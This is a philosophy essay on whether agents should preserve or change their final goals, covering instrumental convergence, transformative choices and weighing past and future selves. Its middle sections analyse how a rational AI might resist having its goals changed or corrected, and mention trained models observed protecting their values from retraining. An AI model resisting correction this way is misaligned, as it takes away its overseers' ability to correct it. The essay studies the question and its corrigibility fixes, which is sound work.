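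The best case for examining a shallow goal is more practical. The man with the goats has little to lose by never asking his question, since he could ask it at any time and would probably give the same answer. Kate was about to spend twenty years pursuing prestige, and she might have realized after an hour's thought that she would rather spend them on something else. Her own values gave her a reason to check, whether or not she would have changed her mind.

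### Which faults can an agent find in her own goals?

An agent can find a fault in her goals if they conflict with something else in her outlook. She may foresee breaking her own plan, have a desire she would rather not have, or be upset by her future once she pictures it properly. Hardly anyone is as consistent as the exponential discounter or Street's eccentric, so most short-sighted people probably have some conflict of this kind, and critics who appeal to it don't need to settle whether temporal neutrality is true.

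These arguments don't work against the perfectly consistent discounter or the man with the goats, but the two don't seem equally innocent. The man with the goats may never give anyone cause to complain, whereas the discounter already knows that he himself will complain in a month, when he is in agony and hates the pain for the same reasons he would hate it today. That is some reason to suspect that he is making a mistake and doesn't merely have unusual tastes, even though he can't discover the mistake from anything he cares about now.

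## Would a rational agent let its own final goals be changed?

The perfectly consistent discounter would refuse a free pill that would make him care about next month, because after taking it he would give up present pleasures for the sake of a time that now means almost nothing to him. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that nearly every rational agent would likewise refuse to have its final goals changed.

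### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. He expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this "goal-content integrity" and listed it, along with survival and resources, among the things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.

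*Preference stability* describes Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to be murdered. He might be content as a murderer, but that gives him no reason to take the pill, because he isn't trying to be content.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and someone offers to change that goal to making only staples.

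| | Paperclips | Staples | Score by present goal | Score by new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Change the goal | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The machine has to decide before the change, using the goal it has then, so it compares 100 with 10 and refuses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains that the only relevant question for the machine is which choice leads to more paperclips. It can therefore refuse without any attachment to its goal as such.

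This conclusion depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument and found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees what a modification would do and judges the results by its current utility function. Without foresight, the machine might install an update that speeds up its factory, not realising that the update also replaces its goal.

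The second condition is easier to see in symbols. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states of the world on future days, and *V*₀ is the machine's present way of scoring them, it should add up

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + …

A different kind of agent scores each day by the goals it will have on that day:

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + …

For this agent, the two options in the table tie at 100, and adopting a goal that any state of the world satisfies would be even better. One could say that its real final goal is to be satisfied, and that it never gives up that goal.

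### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). An ends-rational agent might drop a goal because it saw the goal was worthless. But Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that holds for agents with almost any final goal, however pointless, so they can appeal only to means-rationality.

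Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will wake up tomorrow without the goal unless she presses a button tonight. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays half painted. She painted on the first day, while she wanted a blue wall, and stopped only once she no longer wanted one. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent like this is not means-irrational, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They don't predict that agents will abandon their goals.

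The obvious reply is that Marian made a mistake on the first evening, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and could see that it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button. Southan and colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational for her to make sure she will lack the means to her goal later, for example by throwing away her brushes. They think it is different when she will lack the goal itself, because then she never fails at a goal while she has it.

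This defence seems to confuse failing to take the means to an end with failing to achieve it. If Marian never bothered to buy paint and a neighbour left some on her doorstep, she would get her blue wall, but she would still have been irrational not to buy any. So she can be irrational even if she never fails to achieve a goal she has. On the first evening, pressing the button was a necessary means to something she wanted, and she didn't press it.

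The reply is strongest for goals about how the world will be. Gandhi wants people to be alive tomorrow whether or not he still cares about them then, so his goal gives him a reason not to abandon it. Other goals are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who plans to have cake tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it, so she loses nothing if her appetite goes. Nagel describes a man who wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow although he knows he won't want it then. The man seems odd because most people's wishes about food are conditional in this way.

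Southan and colleagues might get some help from a debate about what means-rationality demands. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) defends the view that people must either intend the necessary means to their ends or not intend the ends. Someone who drops an end meets this requirement as fully as someone who takes the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the objection that this view treats the two responses too much alike. If a man intends to get fit and can't face the gym, deciding that he never cared about fitness looks like an evasion.

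Even if it is always permissible to drop a goal, someone who wants a blue wall still needs a motive to drop that goal. An agent that chooses whatever its present goals rate highest will press the button, whether or not refusing would be irrational. The timing problem therefore weakens the claim that rationality forbids abandoning a goal more than it weakens the prediction that such agents will tend to keep theirs.

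### Preserving randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires as a score for every way the world might turn out, and treats the scores as random, with the same expected value for every world. Each score is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it, and learning one score tells us nothing about the others. Sia chooses whatever maximises her expected utility. In a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one for her, so we can't predict which she will choose.

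Choices that come in stages are different. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, keeping her desires can't hurt her. Half the time she already prefers *a*, so the change makes no difference, and the other half she prefers *b*, so the change would stop her from getting what she wants.

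Gallow also considers the case where Sia may care about the change itself, so that she can score getting *a* with her old desires differently from getting *a* with new ones. Changing her desires leads to one possible outcome, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. He concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three scores come from the same distribution, the probability is two thirds, since each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite and two of the three require her to keep her desires. With ten options to choose from later, it would be 10/11, or about 91%. Extra options after a change wouldn't help her in the same way, because she would choose among them according to her new desires.

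This supports Bostrom on desire preservation, although Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The support is limited because Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, so he can't say how often she would be in a situation like this one. He also gives a case in which Sia satisfies her current desire better by letting it change. She wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one again. Over 100 rounds she would alternate and press the left button 50 times, whereas to keep her original desire throughout she could never press it.

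The assumption that Sia's desires are random is also strange. It implies that learning she loves a world with a trillion paperclips would give us no evidence about how she would feel about a world with one more. Hardly any agent we might meet or build would have desires like that.

Gallow also points out that agents with ordinary desires don't always pursue what would help them achieve their ends. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Preserving a goal can also take too many resources. If the paperclip machine had to use up 95 of its 100 paperclips to resist the change, it would have 5 left, so it would do better to give in and get 10. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goals, tries to avoid Gallow's objections by assuming no distribution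 over goals at all. But it concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

### What does it take to promote a goal?

Preserving a goal is supposed to be useful because it promotes the goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promoting" means here. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but then we have to say more likely than what.

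One candidate for the baseline is the agent's chance of success just before acting. Sharadin tests this on Artie, who wants tenure. Artie has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. He has a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 75% chance of tenure, and a 2% chance of publishing nothing, in which case he would almost certainly fail. His overall chance of tenure is about 91%. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 75%, so on this account publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure. That can't be right, because publishing sporadically is far better for his chances than publishing nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing fails too, because doing nothing is sometimes the way to get what one wants.

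Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. This makes claims about what promotes almost any goal less alarming. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless those are his only options. Extreme wealth likewise serves almost any goal better than having nothing, but it doesn't serve every goal better than moderate wealth, since a dollar is as good as a million for buying a stick of gum.

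Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world fits that goal better when the agent has counted 99% of the grains than when it has counted half. He argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

His argument is about the pursuit of resources, but his point about comparisons also applies to goal preservation. Keeping the paperclip goal leads to many more paperclips than switching to staples, but no more than switching to a goal that puts paperclips first and uses only the leftover wire for staples. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* points out that in some branches of AI a goal is something a system either achieves or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. If ten is enough, the goal is achieved in both rows of the table, and the machine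 has no reason to refuse the change. It might still keep its goal until the tenth paperclip was finished, in case something went wrong.

So the argument works best against replacing a demanding goal with an unrelated one, as Gandhi's pill would do. It gives much less reason to resist small revisions.

### When present goals favour a change

Omohundro himself allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. The simplest exception is a bribe. If someone offers the paperclip machine 150 paperclips to want staples instead, it can expect 160 paperclips by accepting and 100 by refusing, so it should accept. A threat works the same way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a case where the machine is ordered to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it would lose everything by refusing, even 10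 paperclips are a reason to obey.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the murder pill, for example if a serial killer were hiding under his bed. Suppose the pill would lead Gandhi to commit one murder but allow him to prevent ten. He should take it if his goal is for there to be as few murders as possible, but refuse if his goal is never to be a murderer.

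An agent's goals may also affect how other agents treat it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier to strike deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 70 of the AI's 100 paperclips unless it hands over 40. A pure paperclip maximiser would give in, because it would keep 60 paperclips instead of 30. If the blackmailer knows that the AI would rather lose the 70 than give in, he has no reason to threaten it, and it keeps all 100. The AI needs to change its goals only if blackmailers could tell that it was pretending.

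A commenter on erratio's post suggests that two agents might swap final goals. Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music there is, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about paintings. If they trade goals, each will work enthusiastically at what the other originally wanted. They could instead agree to work for each other, but with a swap neither has to worry about the other slacking.

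In all these cases, as with Schmidtz's maieutic ends, the reason for adopting a goal differs from the reason for pursuing it afterwards. The change is an improvement by the old standard, regardless of the new goal's merits. The machine that accepts the bribe does so because the bribe serves its old goal, not because it has discovered anything good about staples.

According to the reading notes *Instrumental convergence thesis (131-140)*, Bostrom also lists several exceptions, including the resources needed to store a goal and an agent's preferences about its own goals. Giang's wish to care more about frivolity is one such preference.

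An agent can also be unsure what it ultimately values. Suppose a machine wants to make whatever its owner needs, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this is paperclips and a 40% chance that it is staples. If it commits to paperclips, its 100 paperclips are worth 60 on average. If it lets the owner correct it, it can expect to make 100 of the right thing. It should welcome the correction, which doesn't change its final goal of meeting the owner's needs. It would still resist someone who tried to make it stop caring about the owner. If Fehige is right that people can be mistaken about their own ends, many changes in people may be like this. Kate would then have good reason to listen to a friend who doubted that she really wanted prestige.

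Designers may be able to make an agent accept changes to its real final goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that let an agent accept updates without giving it a reason to bring them about. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 100 paperclips if its goal stays the same. If it also valued a change of goal at 100 paperclips, it would have no reason to resist one, but if it valued a change at 101, it would start looking for someone to change it.

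### Agents with vague or conflicting goals

The paperclip machine gives an exact score to every outcome. Some people argue that advanced agents would have to behave as if they did this too, by maximising expected utility, because otherwise someone could exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three pence poorer. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, concludes that this argument fails for AI systems.

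People don't have exact scores for everything. Someone who can't rank a life of research against a life centered on family may have no current view about whether it would be better to care more about family. If she were offered a pill that would make her care more about family, her values might give her no reason to take it or refuse it.

When an agent's goals conflict, it may have reason to change one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Its example is self-preservation, but the same is true of preserving a goal. Suppose a woman gives equal weight to her career and her health, and scores her present life 10 for career and 3 for health. If she were less driven, she would score 8 and 9. By her present values, the total would rise from 13 to 17, so she has good reason to become less ambitious,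 even though her career would suffer. The argument for goal preservation might still apply to her values as a whole, but not to each one separately.

An agent may also have no stable set of goals to protect. *Context-dependent consequentialism* distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from one that pursues goals capably but has different goals in different contexts. The second kind might defend its current goal without caring what it pursues next.

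It can also be hard to say whether a vague goal has changed, as when Kate settles on the respect of good surgeons. Someone could accept many small reinterpretations and end up with values she would have rejected at the beginning.

Even an agent that tries to keep its goals may lose them by making mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift from its original goals exponentially fast as it modifies itself, whereas inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. For instance, if each modification preserved 99% of the match with the original goals, about 37% would be left after a hundred modifications.

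Researchers have observed some trained AI models acting in ways that would protect their current values from further training, but this is evidence about those models and doesn't settle what rationality requires.

Most people would refuse the murder pill, yet they go to university, move abroad and have children, knowing that these things often change what people care about. Sometimes they expect the change to be good by their present values, and sometimes they don't think about it. They also know less than Gandhi, who knows exactly what his pill would do. Someone deciding whether to have a child may have little idea what she would come to value, so she can't easily work out which choice her present values favour.

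## Which values should guide a choice that will change them?

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring too, and was happy. He hadn't wanted to have a boring parent's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit wonders whether he chose rightly, and also who is asking that question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

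She thought that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects. Some decisions are too small for it. A 2021 post on the Oxford University Press blog illustrates her point with a shopper facing a row of identical boxes of corn flakes, who would be silly to deliberate and should just pick one. Big decisions, such as whether to emigrate or have a child, cause a different problem. The theory tells people to choose what they prefer, but a big decision changes what they prefer. Philosophers now often call these transformative choices.

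Ullmann-Margalit suggested breaking a big decision into smaller ones where possible. For example, someone thinking of emigrating can spend a summer abroad first. But some decisions, such as whether to have a child, can't be divided this way, and small steps can add up to a change that the person never considered as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a couple who have coffee, then dinner, and so on. No single step transforms them, but decades later each has preferences and plans that they couldn't have imagined at the start.

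### Not knowing what it will be like

A transformative choice can be hard because the chooser doesn't know what the outcome will be like, or because it will change her values. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, distinguishes the two. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes something central that she cares about. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a parent may be both, and becoming a vampire, another of Paul's examples, would be both. The vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have altered their judgement.

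In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her isn't choosing rationally. The same is true if she decides to remain childless, because she doesn't know what she is turning down.

Critics reply that she can know enough. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which gives people partial knowledge of what the new ones would be like and often lets them estimate how desirable they would find them. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, discusses Mike May, who had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. He couldn't know beforehand what seeing would be like. But he might have thought there was a 50% chance that it would be thrilling, a 35% chance that it would be confusing and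 depressing, and a 10% chance that it would be frightening. He had been thrilled, confused and frightened before, so he could have given each possibility a rough value.

Other people's reports are a risky basis for such estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument by Sarah Moss with an imaginary statistic. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply put her own chance at 50%. When she tries to predict what parenthood will be like for her, she may not even know which of her traits make her an exception.

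What an experience feels like may also matter less than Paul assumes. In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) asked 53 people without children to imagine deciding whether to have one, and to rate the importance of six considerations. What parenthood would feel like received 17% of the total weight on average, slightly less than money (19%) or a partner's wishes (20%). An unknown consideration can't change the decision if the known ones favour one side strongly enough. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner, who wants a child, 35% to money, which favours neither side, and 25% to what parenthood would feel like. With money's weight split evenly, having a child leads by 57.5 to 17.5 before she considers the feeling, and would still lead by 57.5 to 42.5 if the feeling counted entirely against it.

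These people were only imagining the decision, and might weigh things differently if they had to make it. Decision theorists have ways of handling ignorance, and better information reduces it, but information doesn't help in the same way with a change of values. Even if the woman choosing between research and family knew exactly how each life would go and how she would feel about it, she would still have to decide whether to choose by the values she has now or the ones she would have later.

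### Choosing to discover and choosing to commit

Paul suggests basing the choice on the value of discovery instead. As Chang explains, a woman who can't tell how good parenthood would be can still ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and what new preferences she would have. She can put a value on this discovery in advance.

Chang finds it odd to have a child in order to learn what having one is like. Losing a leg would also be a discovery, so the value of discovery can't be the only thing that matters. The proposal also relies on how much the woman values discovery now. If parenthood would make her prefer a quiet, predictable life, she still needs a reason to base the choice on her present curiosity.

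Chang herself thinks a choice can change someone directly, before it has any effects. Suppose having a child would be better for a woman in some ways and worse in others than not having one, and the two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better overall but they aren't equal either. Her existing reasons don't settle the choice, but Chang thinks she can create a new one by committing herself to some feature of parenthood, such as the bond between parent and child. She then has more reason to have a child than not to, and she has become a slightly different person.

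If people could always create reasons like this, a man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff by choosing to jump. Chang avoids this by saying that commitments create reasons only when the existing reasons don't settle the choice. If having a child would make the woman suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice.

Chang's account explains how someone can take part in changing herself, whereas the man in Ullmann-Margalit's story might have drifted into fatherhood just because his friends had children. But by design it gives no advice on *which* option to commit to. It also applies only after someone has established that the options are on a par, and the woman would reject that both now, when she thinks research is clearly better, and later, when she would think family is.

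Chang thinks ordinary decision theory can handle that disagreement. One possible rule is that the woman should follow her present preferences after taking into account what she expects to want later. Learning that she would probably love family life may make her keener on it now. But if it doesn't, this rule lets her ignore the preferences of her later self, who will live with the result for decades.

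### Three searches for a single set of values

Pettigrew considers three solutions that would spare the woman a choice between two sets of values. One is that her basic values never change, much as Stigler and Becker argued about tastes. This works well for Pettigrew's character Erik, whose pension scheme offers to send him to a theme park when he is ninety, for £50. If Erik wants enjoyment throughout his life, he should refuse, because he probably won't enjoy the trip by then. The solution is much less convincing for parenthood. As Pettigrew says, it isn't clear what unchanging value could make someone prefer to be childless before having a child and to be a parent afterwards. Wanting "a fulfilling life" might fit, but it is too vague about what would fulfil that person.

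Under the utility-of-utility solution, the choice depends on which set of values the chooser would prefer to have. Giang takes everything seriously and wishes he cared a little more about frivolity, so on this view he should clearly spend more time with his friend Gail, who he thinks strikes the right balance. But preferences about preferences often change too. A man who is now glad not to care about children will probably be glad to care about them once he has one, so he has to decide which attitude should guide his choice. Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that a desire about a desire has no obvious priority, also applies here.

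According to the one-true-utility solution, there is a single correct way to value outcomes, and the woman should use it or her best estimate of it. If her present and later selves value outcomes differently, at least one of them is mistaken. She should take her later self's opinion seriously if she expects family life to teach her something about what matters, but not if she expects it to exhaust her until she stops thinking about research. Pettigrew finds the claim that only one set of values is correct implausibly strong. Someone can think that cruelty is a mistake without thinking that there is one correct way to weigh discovery against intimacy.

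### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person think of herself as a group of selves with different values. Her present self makes decisions for the whole group until a later self takes over. Future selves have to live with her decisions, so she owes it to them to give their values some weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

The group's score for an option is a weighted sum of the scores that the selves give it. Research life gets 8 from the woman's present self. Choosing it would leave her values as they are, so it would still get 8 later. Family life gets 3 now, but it would change her values and get 12 later. If her present self has a weight of 0.4 and her later self 0.6, the totals are:

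research: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 = 8

family: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.4

She should choose family if her later self gets more than 5/9 of the weight, or about 56%. With equal weights, family scores only 7.5, so she should choose research.

Counting her past self's values can reverse the result. Suppose that at eighteen she gave up a great deal to study, and would have scored research at 10 and family at 2. If that self gets a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.35 and her later self 0.55, research scores higher than family, 8.2 to 7.85.

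The method can also include her uncertainty about how she will change. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains that Pettigrew treats each set of values she might come to have as a separate possibility with its own probability. Suppose that if the woman chooses family, she has a 70% chance of coming to love it and scoring it at 12, and a 30% chance of keeping her current values and still scoring it at 3. Its expected later score is 9.3. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, family's total falls from 8.4 to about 6.8, well below research. She would have to be about 93% sure of the change for family to score higher than research.

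### Where the numbers come from

These calculations assume her two selves' scores are on the same scale. Doubling or halving all of the later self's scores wouldn't change what that self prefers, but it would change how much weight that self needs for family to win.

| Later self's score for family life | Weight needed for family to win |
|---|---|
| 6 | No weight is enough |
| 12 | More than 56% |
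| 24 | More than 24% |

Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by adjusting either the weights or the scale. Methods of aligning the scales, such as anchoring them to pleasures that the change doesn't affect, have to be fairly precise to be useful when the totals are as close as 8 and 8.4.

Randell doubts that the standard method, which uses lotteries, can correctly measure even one self's scores. Suppose someone's best outcome scores 10 and her worst scores 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or a lottery with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 7.5. But a mountaineer values reaching the summit partly because she might have failed. The method measures how much she would value reaching it for certain, which is a different achievement. Randell thinks many transformative choices resemble mountaineering.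 For example, a teacher may be proud of still caring about her students partly because she could have become as jaded as her colleagues.

Randell accepts that not all risks add value, and a danger to one's child surely doesn't. The objection seems to show that some scores are inaccurate, but it doesn't undermine the idea of adding up selves. The objection matters most when the totals are close, which is when people most need help.

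Another objection, which Randell attributes to Yoaav Isaacs, is that no compromise between selves is necessary, because people can take their future values into account in their present ones. The woman's present score of 3 for family life may already reflect that she would come to love it. If so, giving weight to her later self's 12 counts that fact twice. To use Pettigrew's method, she has to separate what she thinks of family life now from any concern for the person she would become, and she may find that hard.

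Even with perfect measurements, the woman would still need the weights. In a review of Pettigrew's book, Burri (2022) points out that Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Both of her choices are consistent with some set of weights, so the theory doesn't rule out either. Pettigrew agrees that rationality leaves the weights open, and argues separately that some are more reasonable than others. He thinks people should give more weight to selves who resemble their present self, for instance in memories and values. This makes them less likely to abandon their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy.

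### May one self bind another?

Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will one day be rich. He wants to give his wealth to the peasants, but expects to become conservative and want to keep it. As Chang describes the case, he draws up a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to revoke it. Christine Korsgaard objected that this puts his wife in an impossible position, because if he begs her in middle age to cancel the contract, she will wrong either the young man she promised or the older man in front of her.

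Ulysses also bound his later self, by having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens. But the song would drive him mad only temporarily, whereas the Russian's older self will be sane and his conservative values will last. Pettigrew notes that taking away an option a later self would have chosen seems to reduce that self's autonomy, unless autonomy belongs to the whole person rather than to each self.

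Adding up both selves' preferences can make the conflict worse. Suppose each self gives its own preferences a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4, and each scores its preferred use of the money at 10 and the alternative at 0. The young man calculates that giving the money away wins by 6 to 4. His older self, using the same method, will find that keeping it wins by 6 to 4. The young man can foresee this, so he has a reason to bind his older self, who will have an equally good reason to resent being bound.

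Many people will side with the young Russian, but perhaps only because they approve of his cause. A selfish young landowner might expect to become generous and tie up his estate so that he can never give any of it away. He seems to have much less right to do this, although his relation to his older self is the same as the Russian's.

Burri uses a similar pair of cases against Pettigrew. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his future pension to effective charities, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment, partly because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, which Burri finds hard to accept. Burri suggests giving more weight to morally better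 values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but someone then has to judge which values are better before adding them up.

### Favouring selves like one's own

On Oxford University Press's blog, Pettigrew raises a further problem with favouring similar selves. He has seen many people move to the political right as they age, and thinks he might too. If he were making a will he could never change, he wouldn't want to give full weight to a future self whose views he abhors. Yet if he always gives less weight to selves with different values, he will never make a choice he expects to change his values very much. He calls this parochial, because he thinks many outlooks very unlike his own are perfectly reasonable.

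"Never" may be a little strong, since a high score can make up for a low weight. Even if the woman's later self had a weight of only 0.3, she should still choose family if that self would score it at 20. But then the method favours whichever unfamiliar self would be most satisfied, whatever would satisfy it. Suppose she could take a pill that made her love collecting bottle tops, a life that she scores at 0 now and would score at 30 afterwards. With the same weight of 0.3, the pill gets 9, which is more than research gets.

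Pettigrew could give the collector even less weight because she is so unlike the woman now. But the same rule would count against a slaveholder's son spending a year among abolitionists, because the more completely they would change his mind, the less weight he would give to the man he would become. To treat his case differently from the pill, he would need some reason to think that the abolitionists' values are better than his own, and he can't get one from a weighted sum of how satisfied his various selves would be.

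## Does being glad of a change afterwards show that it was an improvement?

If a year among abolitionists changes the slaveholder's son, he will almost certainly be glad that he went. But a young abolitionist who spends a year among slaveholders and adopts their views will be glad too. People often decide what to do by predicting whether they will be glad afterwards. For example, someone choosing between watching a film and working for the evening might choose to work because they think "I'll be glad I did it".

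### Being glad of a bad choice

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is a good way to decide about the evening's work, but not about everything. She imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier later and that a baby now could keep her from getting a good education, but also that she would love the child and never wish that he didn't exist. If expecting to be glad were reason enough, she should conceive now. But if she waits until her twenties and has a son called Tommy, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy wouldn't exist. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting.

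According to Harman, she can still choose wrongly even if she would be glad of either choice, because her life will go so much better if she waits. The better choice also isn't always the one a person would be more glad of. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. Yet she would be passionately glad of a fifth child if she had one, and only mildly glad of having been prudent if she didn't.

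Harman denies that the young mother's gladness would be a mistake. A woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably be glad that she didn't, because she loves her child. Before she conceived, there was no child for her to love, so it would have been unreasonable for her to prefer having a child at fourteen.

The argument "I'll be glad I did it" seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, someone who reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be a worse judge by then, should have that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible. Someone who knows that tomorrow she will have good grounds to believe that a bridge is unsafe should believe it today, since the facts about the bridge will be the same. But which preferences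 are reasonable for her can depend on whom she loves, and that can change.

Most of Harman's cases involve love for a particular person, but one is closer to a change of values. Someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She expects the army to make her tough and respectful of authority, and to approve of being that way afterwards. Harman thinks this expected approval doesn't show that the person should join. Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that the principle might fail only where love is involved. Harman replied that once it has failed anywhere, we have no reason to trust it elsewhere.

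That reply seems right about the principle, but the army case is less clear than the teenager's. The recruit might discover that she had challenged authority mostly to get out of work, and then her approval would rest on something she had learned. Or the training might simply make her like obedience. She would approve in either case, so her approval alone wouldn't show which had happened.

### Asking every possible future self

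Parents often tell children that they will be glad of something later. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, tests this reasoning with a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but hardly anyone would say that it justified breaking the boy's legs.

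Howard argues that the father's mistake was to consider only one future. He should also have asked how his son would feel about growing up with his legs intact. Howard proposes that later attitudes support a choice when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Working that evening instead of watching the film meets this test if the film would have left the person annoyed with herself the next day. How glad someone would be doesn't matter, so Mary can't justify having a fifth child by how passionately she would love it.

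The clown would have been glad of his father's choice either way, so Howard needs another reason to favour intact legs. She points out that the father was deliberately reducing his son's options. The son might then cope by talking himself into being glad, and the father couldn't tell that gladness from real approval, however much he himself loved clowning.

Sometimes a person would reasonably be glad of either outcome, and then the proposal gives no answer. Harman and Howard both discuss hearing parents who are deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have cochlear implants, devices that help some deaf people perceive speech. If Stevie grows up deaf, he will probably value the deaf community and the person it has helped him become. If he has the implants, he will probably be glad of them. Harman thinks that deafness is worse than hearing and that parents should cure it if they can.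 Howard doesn't share that view, but she agrees that Stevie's later gladness can't settle whether he should have the implants.

Many changes of values are like Stevie's case. If the slaveholder's son stays at home, he will probably be glad that he never listened to those people. Howard could call this gladness unreasonable, but to show that it is, she would need to say what is wrong with his values, and she can't learn that from his own attitudes.

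Someone could also arrange for people to be glad of one choice and sorry about the other. Suppose a cult makes its members happy and convinces everyone who turns it down that they have missed their only chance of salvation. Members will be glad they joined and the others will regret refusing, which is the pattern Howard asks for. She can exclude the cult only because she also requires the gladness and regret to be reasonable.

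### Why approval proves so little

Howard discusses a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to make a patient give up a philosophical belief. Afterwards the patient sincerely approves of her new belief and of the treatment. Rawls thought that her approval had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist was justified. The psychiatrist could say that the treatment was permissible because she would be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she would be glad is that he treated her.

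Howard thinks Rawls dismissed the patient too quickly. All values have causes, and the patient may have developed reasons for her new outlook that she can defend independently. A child who dreads piano lessons may later love music because of them, and this doesn't make her love of music suspect.

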